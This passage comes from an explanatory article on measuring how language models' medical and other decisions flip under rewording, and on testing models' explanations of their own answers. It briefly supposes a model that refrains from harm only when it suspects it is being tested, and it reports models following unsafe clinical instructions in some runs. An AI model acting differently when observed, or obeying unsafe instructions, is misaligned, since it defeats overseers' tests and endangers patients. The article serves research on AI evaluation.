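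Correlated features cause a separate problem for attribution. One version of SHAP fills in missing features with values that are typical given the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work showing that this can give a large attribution to a feature the model ignores. Because patients with a high lactate tend to have a fast pulse, a score that used only lactate might appear to depend on heart rate, even though no error in the heart rate could flip the decision.

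In images, it isn't obvious what counts as a feature. A single pixel rarely means anything, and a sufficient set of 450 pixels is hard to interpret. Many methods group pixels into patches, but the grouping can change the explanation. Fokkema and colleagues tested this on an automatic check that rejects profile pictures when the person and the background are too similar in brightness. They used LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered versions of an image. For one rejected picture, LIME gave a useful explanation with automatically chosen patches, but not when the researchers defined the person and the background as the two patches. For another, every method they tried failed. The gradient was zero everywhere because the check uses the squared difference in brightness, which has no slope when the person and the background are equally bright. Darkening the background would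 still have got the picture accepted.

To test a patch of an image, the tester also has to replace it with something. Blacking it out can show that the model relies on it, but a camera is unlikely to produce that error. Poor lighting or a slight loss of focus changes nearly every pixel, by related amounts. For a test of input errors, the features should therefore be quantities such as brightness, blur and rotation, each with its own bound. The tester can then look for minimal flipping sets among them, as with lactate and pressure, and might find that the decision changes only when a photograph is both dark and blurred.

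## Measuring how often a language model's decision changes when the text is reworded

The invented patient's lactate has an error bound of ±0.2, but no data sheet gives a margin of error for a sentence. The number of changed words can't serve as one, because it doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Inserting "no" before "chest pain" adds one word and reverses the finding, while a doctor could reword a whole referral letter without changing any of its findings.

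Testers usually specify a set of edits in place of an error bound, and check that each edited text keeps the meaning that matters to the decision. The edits should produce texts that could easily have been written. For example, the same patient might have written more anxiously on another day, or another nurse might have entered the blood pressure before the lactate. Numbers in the text still have their ordinary error bounds, so a tester can also change a lactate of 2.3 to 2.1.

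Suppose a language model reads a short note about the invented patient, which gives the four values and adds that he feels tired, and then decides whether to refer him. These are five common families of edit, with the ways in which each could alter the meaning by accident:

| Family | Example | Possible change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Tired" becomes "really tired" | The symptom may now sound more severe |
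| Format | A summary replaces the note | The summary may leave out a value |
| Order | Blood pressure comes before lactate | Events may seem to happen in a different sequence |
| Gender | "He" becomes "she" | Some risks and normal ranges differ by sex |
| Irrelevant detail | The note adds that he came by bus | He may seem well enough to travel alone |

### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

Researchers often have a language model write the edits, which depend a good deal on the instructions it gets. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a small model, Llama-3-8B, to make patients' messages more "colorful" with exclamations such as "wow" and adverbs such as "really". A larger follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave GPT-4o worked examples and stricter limits. GPT-4o could add at most one or two intensifiers per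 sentence and could not use capitals or labels such as "urgent". For example, it changed a patient's statement that their arms "sometimes hurt" after a sneeze to "really sometimes hurt".

A program can check that an edit keeps every number, drug name and "not", but it can't determine whether the word "really" makes a described symptom more severe. In the flu example at the start, changing "strong" to "moderate" helped change the diagnosis.

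Lists of forbidden words have similar gaps. Before changing patients' gender, *Sense and Sensitivity* removed cases that contained terms such as "pregnancy" or "prostate". One of its sample cases, a 19-year-old woman with a haemoglobin of 11 g/dL, contains none of the listed terms. But the normal range for haemoglobin is higher in men, so changing her gender to male makes the same result more abnormal.

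The best way to check whether an edit changed the meaning is probably to have some experts make the decision from the original text and others from the edited text. Each expert reads only one version, because someone who sees both can spot the edit and disregard it. If the two groups' decisions differ, the edit may have changed the meaning, or the experts may disagree with one another regardless of the edit. A third group that also reads the original helps distinguish these explanations by showing how much experts' decisions differ when the text is the same.

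### Separating the effect of an edit from chance

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes a multiple-choice problem about a complex number. A model still gave the right answer, E, when the question was rephrased, but it answered A when the equation came before the question. The change in order seems to have changed the answer, but many language models choose their words partly at random, so the model might also have answered A on another run of the original.

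The tester runs each original text and its edited versions several times with the same settings, then compares the decisions on each edited version with those on the original. For example, the model might refer an invented patient in 8 of 10 runs on the original note but in 3 of 10 runs on a more anxiously worded version.

| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Pairs that disagree | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
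| Original with edited | 100 | 8 × 7 + 2 × 3 = 62 | 62% |
| Original with itself | 45 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 36% |
| Edited with itself | 45 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 47% |

A tester who ran each version once would have a 62% chance of seeing a flip. But two runs of the same version also disagree 41% of the time, averaged over the two versions. The excess flip rate is therefore 62 − 41 = 21 percentage points. For a whole test, the tester averages this rate over all the cases and computes a confidence interval that treats each case, not each run, as one observation.

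If the model refers with probability p on the original and q on the edited text, the excess flip rate has a simple form:

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The excess flip rate is zero only if the edit leaves the chance of referral unchanged, but squaring the difference makes small shifts look very small. An edit that lowers the chance of referral from 80% to 70% has an excess flip rate of only 1 point, yet it would mean 10 fewer referrals for every 100 such patients. The tester should therefore also report p − q, which shows the size and direction of the change.

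Subtracting the average disagreement among reruns of each version from the disagreement between the two versions accounts for the randomness in both. Subtracting only the disagreement among reruns of the original can give misleading results. Suppose an edit raised referrals from 8 in 10 to 10 in 10. The two versions would disagree in 20% of pairs, reruns of the original in 36%, and reruns of the edited version in none. Subtracting only the original's 36% gives −16 points, even though the edit changed the referral rate. Subtracting the 18% average gives about +2.

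The result also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Suppose the model gives "refer" a probability of 55% on the original note and 45% on the edited one. If it answers at random in those proportions, the excess flip rate is 1 point. At a temperature of zero, it always gives the more probable answer, so reruns never disagree and the edit flips the decision every time, an excess of 100 points. Each figure is correct for its own temperature, so the tester should use the same settings as the deployed system.

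Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces the variation between reruns but does not remove it. If each run has an 80% chance of referral, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, and two majority votes of three runs each disagree 19% of the time.

#### Flips that averages hide

A comparison of average accuracy can miss most of the flips. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that answers questions about images. Shifting the images slightly made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, so accuracy barely changed even though more than 1,300 answers did. The study picked each answer by the probabilities the model assigned to the options, with no random choice, so the shifts caused every flip.

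They also used two measures that apply equally well to text: the share of edited images that got a different answer (7.9% over all types of edit) and the share of original images with at least one edited version that did (37.6%). The second is the closest such a test comes to measuring worst-case stability, but it can only rise as the tester tries more edits. It also needs to be compared with reruns of the unedited text. If two runs of the same text disagree 5% of the time, ten edits that have no effect would still appear to change the decision in about 40% of cases.

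Control edits help show what kind of change matters. Writing a misleading answer on the image changed 19.2% of the model's answers, while random characters in the same box changed 6.4% and an empty box changed 4.3%. For text, when testing a change of tone, the control can be a neutral paraphrase by the same editing model.

#### How much reruns vary in practice

In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models on cases that contained an unsafe request, such as skipping follow-up blood tests to save work. Each model chose among four responses, two of them harmful. The researchers varied the pressure in the request, for example by presenting it as an order from a superior, and worded each kind of pressure in three ways so that no single phrase would determine the result. They ran every combination ten times.

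The study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. Market Business News reports that the model gave the same category of response every time in 80.4% of the groups of ten runs. In the other 19.6%, at least one run differed. The share of pairs of runs that disagree in such a group ranges from 20%, when one run differs from the other nine, to 82%, when the runs are spread evenly over four responses. Over all groups, between 4% and 16% of pairs therefore disagreed, if the categories were the four responses. A rewording test that ran these models only once on each wording could show flips at that rate even if the edits had no effect.

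Some of this variation may come from the order of the response options. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced harmful AI choices*, the researchers randomized that order, so the ten prompts may not have been identical. Reordering the options can change some models' answers. *SO-Arena* (2026) scored 18 models on whether they kept their answer when only the order of the options changed, and 14 scored above 0.8. The two models that did best on a reliability score that includes this measure ranked sixth and eighth on performance.

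Reruns also allowed Omar and colleagues to detect small effects. Without a safety reminder in the prompt, the models made a harmful choice in 14.3% of runs when the request carried no pressure and in 16.0% when it came as an order from a superior. A few runs of a few cases could not reveal a difference of 1.7 percentage points, but the study had more than ten million runs.

A test can also combine reruns and rewordings in one score. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly on a single try, but only 85% when it must also be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. The combined score makes sense for users, who care about both kinds of failure, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the variants.

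### Using physicians as the reference

People also react to wording, so a model's flip rate is more informative when compared with that of people making the same decision. *The MedPerturb Dataset* was an early attempt at this comparison, using 800 clinical texts, some original and some edited. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, and 36 medical students answered yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient needed a visit, and whether the patient needed a test, a referral or another medical resource. Three students read each text.

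The researchers concluded that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one. Mutual information is a poor measure of stability when one answer is very common. A decision-maker who orders a test for half the patients and changes 10% of decisions after an edit scores 0.53 bits, while one who orders a test for 98% of patients and never changes a decision scores 0.14. The models recommended home care for almost nobody and tests for almost everybody, so they would have scored low even if they had never changed a decision.

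Edits to the format reversed the pattern, changing the students' recommendations more than the models'. The students recommended more home care and fewer tests when they read a summary of a simulated conversation between doctor and patient than when they read the original case. Their different decisions may have been reasonable, because the summary would lack an important symptom if the simulated doctor had never asked about it.

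#### *Sense and Sensitivity*

The 2026 follow-up kept the three questions and improved much of the design. Gourabathina and colleagues started with 1,954 cases, drawn from posts on a Reddit medical forum, messages from cancer patients, and teaching and exam cases. Edited versions brought the total to 6,232 texts. One edit swapped the patient's gender and another removed it. Two more, used only on the forum posts and cancer messages, made the tone more colourful in one version and more uncertain in the other.

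Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience read 2,454 of the texts. Three physicians read each text, and none saw two versions of the same case. Their majority vote on the original text served as the correct answer for every version. Five models answered each question three times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

| Reader | Accuracy, all original texts | Forum posts, original | Forum posts, colourful | Change where the physicians' majority stayed the same (points) |
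|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 88.1% | 83.1% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 89.9% | 79.8% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 85.8% | 71.4% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 86.1% | 80.8% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 73.2% | 61.2% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 69.5% | 64.2% | −1.3 |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original texts, but the colourful tone lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points across the forum posts and cancer messages combined, and Qwen's by 15.9 points. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by more than 12 points under each of the four edits, so its drop was not specific to tone.

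The physicians' accuracy fell too, by 5 points on the colourful forum posts, about as much as Llama's and MedGemma's. Part of the physicians' fall comes from the scoring method. On the original text, each physician's own vote counts towards the majority that serves as the correct answer, which raises the physicians' score. Different physicians judged the edited text, and their answers are scored against that same majority, which doesn't include their votes.

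An edit may also have changed the case in a way that mattered medically. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. The last column of the table shows the result, averaged over the four edits and three questions. GPT-4o's average loss shrank to 3.6 points, but some individual losses remained large. When patients sounded uncertain, its accuracy in judging whether they needed a visit fell from 96.0% to 86.6%.

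The physicians' figure of +0.8 in that column is weak evidence of how steady they are, because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians agreed. The number of cases the researchers had to discard is more informative. The physicians' majority changed in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the question. No second panel read the original texts, so we can't tell how much of this came from the edits and how much from ordinary disagreement between physicians.

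Small changes in wording led the models to make recommendations that physicians disagreed with. In one case, a cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. The edited message mentioned "some" difficulty and asked whether a side effect was "likely". The physicians recommended a visit and a test for either version. Four of the five models did the same for the original message but recommended neither for the edited one. In another case, about stomach pain after a spicy lunch, rewriting the message in an uncertain tone led all five models to recommend a test that the physicians thought unnecessary.

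MedGemma's small losses show why a flip rate should be reported alongside accuracy. MedGemma scored 74% on these questions, while a model that gave every patient the most common answer would score about 84% and never flip.

*Sense and Sensitivity* does not report how often identical reruns disagreed, so readers cannot calculate an excess flip rate from its published results. The correction for that disagreement would probably be small. Four of the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, and DeepSeek always chose the most probable word, so reruns should have agreed most of the time. The changes in accuracy also understate the number of flips, because changes from wrong to right cancel changes from right to wrong. A 3.6-point loss in accuracy means that at least 3.6% of decisions changed, and the true share could be much higher.

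#### Newer models

All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best available at the end of 2026, so these percentages should not be applied to current systems. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader and more recent set of 41 models from eight developers. It presented each of 19 mental-health cases in three ways, as a clinician's note about a patient, a caregiver's description of a relative and a patient's own message. A psychiatrist reviewed the wording over four rounds, and each model answered every prompt three times.

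The recommendations differed with who was asking. Many models answered clinicians as a colleague would and gave patients and caregivers simpler, more hedged advice. Not all of this is instability, since a psychiatrist would also answer a colleague and a patient differently. The versions also differ in content. In the depression case, the clinician gives the diagnosis and calls it moderate, while the patient writes only of having been "really depressed" for four months. If the recommendation changes between those two texts, the cause could be the diagnosis, the spelling or the identity of the person asking. To test rewording alone, the tester would have to change these one at a time.

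### Edits that ought to change the decision

A model that ignored the patient's message would have an excess flip rate of zero. The tester should therefore also make edits that ought to change the decision, and count how often they do. Language models often failed this test in the drug-safety cases described earlier, such as the one about lowering a dose.

It is best to score such cases in pairs and count a pair as correct only if both decisions are right. A model that lowers every patient's dose gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

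A 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* was more encouraging. Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and Stav Andelman tested six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary medical care. For each recommendation, they wrote ten cases in which the patient did not need the test or treatment and five in which the patient did, according to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*. A young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman who has had breast cancer and now has new back pain at night may well need one.

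The models wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6% of answers and recommended unnecessary care in 5.4%. If a tester randomly paired cases that needed care with cases that didn't, no more than about 6% of the pairs would contain an error, so these models rarely gave the same advice to patients who needed different advice. The researchers asked each question three times, and Ariel says in the ynet interview *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?* that the models rarely changed their recommendations.

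Most of the errors concerned two topics. The models recommended unnecessary ultrasound scans for small thyroid nodules in 42.8% of answers and unnecessary heart tracings for low-risk patients in 28.3%. American specialist societies disagree about scanning such nodules, so some of those answers may reflect that disagreement. Laban said in The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* that the rate of unnecessary testing on identical cases ranged from below 10% to 80% across models.

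These results look much better than those on drug safety, probably because the cases are easier. The two patients with back pain differ in age, sex, medical history and the timing of the pain, and a history of cancer is a standard warning sign. The drug-safety questions depended on a single fact, such as one kidney value. The back-pain cases also can't show which difference the models responded to. To find that out, the tester would have to give the young man a history of cancer and change nothing else.

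A decision can also change in the wrong direction. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai published a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health that used 60 patient scenarios and 960 interactions. *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describing the product's suicide alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they planned to harm themselves. Counting changed answers would have made the product look responsive, so the tester has to write down the expected direction of each change before running the test.

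Some edits may rightly change the decision in one case but not in another. Basu (2026) designed an experiment in which four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, read cases with and without a statement of what the patient values. A patient's wish to avoid surgery should count for a lot when two treatments work equally well, but for much less when only surgery will save the patient's life. The tester therefore needs clinicians to judge, for each case, whether adding the statement should change the decision.

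## Finding what in a text changed a language model's answer

A flip rate shows that rewording a text changed the decision, but not which words were responsible. In the invented example, an anxious rewording of the patient's note cut referrals from 8 runs in 10 to 3 in 10, and the two versions might differ in a dozen phrases. To find the phrase that mattered, a tester can edit the text and rerun the model, ask the model what would have changed its answer, or read the numbers the network computes internally as it processes the text. Only editing and rerunning measures the effect of a change. The other two methods give predictions, which the tester can check by editing the text and rerunning the model.

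### Editing the text and rerunning

The simplest approach is to delete one part of the prompt at a time. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) splits each prompt into three components and collects five new answers after each deletion. In one puzzle about how long some workers need for a job, deleting the instruction to convert the units changed all five answers. Deleting the size of the job and the workers' speeds changed only one, although this information is necessary to solve the puzzle. Without it, the model answered with small numbers of hours, and four of the five answers happened to match its original answer of 1.

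A part of the text can therefore be essential and still have a low flip rate when deleted. Replacing the speeds with other values would probably have shown that the answer depends on them. Replacement is also a better test of input errors, because a nurse who misreads a lactate of 2.1 as 2.3 records a wrong value rather than leaving the field blank.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a pipeline called CHIVE that looks for odd behaviour in a language model and then edits prompts to find the cause. It has four steps:

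1. *Sample.* The pipeline runs the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* An investigator, usually the model Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. *Investigate.* The investigator thinks of possible causes and edits the prompt to test each one. After every edit, the pipeline collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes-or-no question for each. A thorough investigation takes 10 to 15 edits.
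4. *Verify.* A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The fixed question is needed because free text has no single answer that can flip. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) handles this similarly by assuming that a classifier can detect the characteristic of interest in the output.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9, as if max were the upper limit. These are some of the edits that the investigator tried:

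| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |

The parameter names caused most of the errors, and the rest of the script contributed little. Changing either name alone removes most of the errors, so each name by itself is close to a minimal flipping set. Renaming both was more than necessary, just as changing the heart rate was in the worst corner of the invented patient's box.

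Each edit needs many responses because, as with rewordings, some edits in a long series will appear to work by luck. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the rates in two batches of 30 responses will differ by 30 percentage points or more about 3% of the time, but by 50 points or more only about once in 7,000 comparisons. When Karvonen and colleagues turn their experiments into test questions, they count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points, count it as having no effect if the rate moved by at most 15, and leave out the edits in between.

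A full investigation costs about $1.90 in investigator and judge fees, excluding the computing needed to run the model under study. About half of that pays for the investigation and most of the rest for five verdicts from the judge, though Karvonen and colleagues think one verdict would probably be enough. Using a cheaper investigator brought the cost below a tenth of Opus's. The cost is negligible for a hospital that wants to know why one referral decision flipped, but the cost of running an investigation for every patient might not be.

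#### Edits that change several things at once

An edit to a text can easily change more than the tester intended. For example, renaming min to "offset" removes a misleading name but also adds a helpful one, because the parameter is an offset. The low error rate after that edit could come from either change. Replacing max with "a" avoids this problem because "a" is not a descriptive name.

Karvonen and colleagues use three filters to remove unclear experiments from their test set:

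- A judge rates how concrete the proposed cause is. It rejects vague ones, such as a combination of story elements that somehow leads to a particular character name.
- Another model receives only a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and makes the edit in its own way. The experiment survives if the result is the same. About 90% do.
- A judge compares the original and edited prompts without knowing the result, and flags edits that changed more than one thing. About 90% pass.

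For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 experiments remained after filtering. The test for concrete causes, combined with a step that balanced the numbers of successful and unsuccessful edits, removed the most. A tester with only one flip to explain can't discard it, but can still apply the second filter by making the same change in two or three different wordings. If only one wording changes the decision, the cause is probably something in that wording rather than the fact it was meant to alter.

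### Asking the model

Asking a model why it gave an answer takes one extra message, and the explanation is usually plausible, but it can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, a list of 14 television shows and had it pick two for a short story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was also first in the list. When it was moved to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

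A more demanding test asks the model for a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different answer. To check the reply, a tester has to know what the smallest such change really is, which is infeasible for ordinary text because the possible edits are endless. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using tables small enough to run each model on every combination of values. They could then look up a model's decision for any altered case and find exactly which change was smallest. In one table, the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 from their age (80 possible values) and education (24 levels), which makes 1,920 combinations. The others are about house prices (1,600 combinations) and heart disease (1,936).

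They judged each counterfactual in two ways. It is valid if the model makes the other decision when it sees the altered case in a new conversation. It is minimal if it goes no further than it has to, which they measure by the excess distance:

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

Here z is the original case, z′ is the model's counterfactual and z* is the nearest case with the other decision. The distance d divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results over all features, so it can't exceed 1. Suppose lowering a patient's systolic pressure from 140 to 130 is the smallest change that flips a prediction of heart disease. Pressures in the table run from 110 to 180 and there are four features, so the distance from z to z* is (10/70)/4, or 0.036. If the model's counterfactual lowers the pressure to 110 instead, its distance from z is 0.107, an excess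 of 0.071.

Mayne and colleagues asked seven models for counterfactuals, first without any limit on the size of the change and then with an instruction to make it as small as possible. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gave these results:

| Table | Valid, no limit | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change requested | Excess distance if valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
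| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

With no limit on the size of the change, o3 always changed the decision but overshot by up to half the width of the table. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house available in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, it usually proposed one too small to change the decision. The other six models showed the same trade-off. Across all seven, the average share of proposed changes that worked on the income table fell from 97% to 36% when the models were asked for the smallest change. No model found the smallest change that would work in more than 32% of cases on any table.

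The models' inconsistency doesn't explain much of these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain much either, at least for the reasoning models. When given four altered houses, o3 picked the one closest to the original every time.

A likelier explanation is that the models weren't trying to predict their own answers. None of 30 samples of written reasoning from one DeepSeek model addressed whether the model itself would change its answer, and the samples often treated the decision as another system's. But telling the model to predict its own answers for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21% to 23%, so a failure to try can't fully explain the low validity.

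Both kinds of failure matter for a test of input errors. Suppose a language model applied the invented rule and was asked about the patient's lactate. The answer "I would not have referred him at 1.0" would be true, but it would hide that any value below 1.975 would also have prevented the referral. If the model said "I would not have referred him at 2.2", that would be false, because the score at 2.2 is 0.68, which still leads to a referral. It would also make the decision look more sensitive to errors in lactate than it is.

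### Why larger models did better on film reviews

A later study is more favourable to asking the model itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then tried to reverse its own answer by editing the text as little as possible, and classified the edited version. On the film reviews, the share of edits that reversed the answer rose from 3% for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 82% for one with 70 billion. For Qwen models it rose from 17% to 94%. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points on average over both tasks.

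Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models did better. The different ranges of model size probably explain part of this contrast. Most of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues measured came between 1 billion and about 8 to 14 billion parameters, where models go from barely managing the task to mostly managing it. On film reviews, the 8-billion-parameter Llama already reached 80%. The smallest model whose size Mayne and colleagues give has 27 billion parameters, so their comparison starts above that range.

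Model size can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because they used nearly the same large model. Llama 3.1 70B reversed its own answer with 82% to 96% of its edits to text, depending on the task and the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B did so with only 10% to 25% of its edits to tables when asked for the smallest change.

The tasks differ in how much information a model needs about its own behavior. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a review calls a film "dull, predictable", and the edited version calls it engaging and enjoyable. Almost any classifier would reverse its answer after that edit, so a model can succeed by using the meanings of the words. But the floor area at which a model starts to value a house above $1.5 million depends on that model's own decision boundary, which word meanings don't reveal.

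The studies also measure the size of a change differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text remains, while Mayne and colleagues measure how far the edit goes past the nearest flip. For the largest Qwen model, about 22% of a film review changed. A shorter edit might have been enough, but nobody can list all possible reviews, and Kalyvas and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the smallest edit. Their results may therefore be closer to those Mayne and colleagues got with no limit on the change, where validity was also high. Restoring the changed phrases one at a time, as with the inputs of a known flip, could show how many were necessary.

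The prompt also affects the edits a model makes. Kalyvas and colleagues sometimes asked the model to list the words that led to its answer and then change only those. This usually produced smaller edits, and more of them fell on words people had marked as important, but the edits did not reverse the answer more reliably. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the success rate fell from 94% to 83%. So an explanation can look more convincing to people even when it describes the model less accurately.

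### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes a text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have built tools that translate these into something readable, in the hope of seeing what the model is responding to. Karvonen and colleagues tested three:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
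- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of the activations at a given word.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations down into separate features, each with a short label.

The test used the experiments from CHIVE. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript of the model's behaviour and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 points. In some runs, Claude could also query one of the tools up to five times. The score is the chance that Claude gives a higher probability to an edit that works than to one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

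| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

In experiments on Gemma, no tool improved the predictions of any of the three models, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with more queries per case, and after an AI agent spent a night trying to improve how Opus used the tools.

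The tools did influence the predictions. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped it from looking up xqc. Because xqc is a famous streamer and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, Opus concluded that the default didn't matter. Without the tool, Opus had noticed the default and predicted correctly.

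The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions tended to mention both the edited feature and the behaviour without linking them. They included the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. Opus had to infer the link for the rest, usually from clues that were also in the transcript.

Some researchers value such tools more for suggesting possible causes than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and in every case the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are few, but they suggest that thinking of a plausible cause is often easier than choosing between several.

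*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tests only behaviours whose cause can be changed by editing the prompt, so a tester could have made the edit instead of using the tools. The tools are more useful where no clean edit exists. In a note on the forum version of the paper, one of the researchers gives the example of a model that refrains from serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested. Checking this by experiment would require a scenario that looks entirely real, which is very hard to build.

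The tools could also only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change activations and observe the effect, because that comes close to running the experiment itself. Their result is therefore not evidence against those methods, or against future tools for reading activations. In their summary for Anthropic, which uses such tools in its safety reports on new models, they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' output as no more than "suggestive evidence". Rewording a referral letter takes seconds, so there is little reason to rely on the tools at all in that case.

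### Training models to predict the effect of edits

Training might help if models are poor at predicting their own answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, each on tens of thousands of CHIVE experiments. They gave each model its own earlier response and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour.

They then tested the models on a kind of question that was not in the training data. Some prompts contained the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Others were exam questions with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed view of the answer. The model had to predict whether removing the opinion or hint would change its answer. Removing it changed the answer in exactly half of the cases, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

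| Model | What the edit removes | Accuracy before training | After training | Opus 4.8, reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint in exam question | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hint in exam question | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the small model almost always predicted that its answer would change, and the large one that it wouldn't. Training helped both, but unevenly, and the large model still identified only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had decided its answer. Opus had an advantage on the exam questions, because a hint is less likely to have mattered when the answer is right anyway.

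The trained models also improved on new CHIVE experiments, where they did about as well as Opus. But the training doesn't seem to have given them special insight into themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), however, found that Qwen3-8B was better than other models at predicting the effect of changes to its own activations. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs.

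Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effect of edits, but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from ordinary models do help an observer predict their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because that study tested classification of structured tables, while theirs tested odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

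Training a model to explain its answers also changes its behaviour, so explanations learned from its old answers might no longer fit. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that explanations can still match the new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how removing a cue would change its answer, using labels from before the training, and penalised it for drifting from its original answers. Some answers still changed. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the old behaviour better. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records therefore can't assume that the model's explanations match its new behaviour.

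### Rerunning the edit in a fresh context

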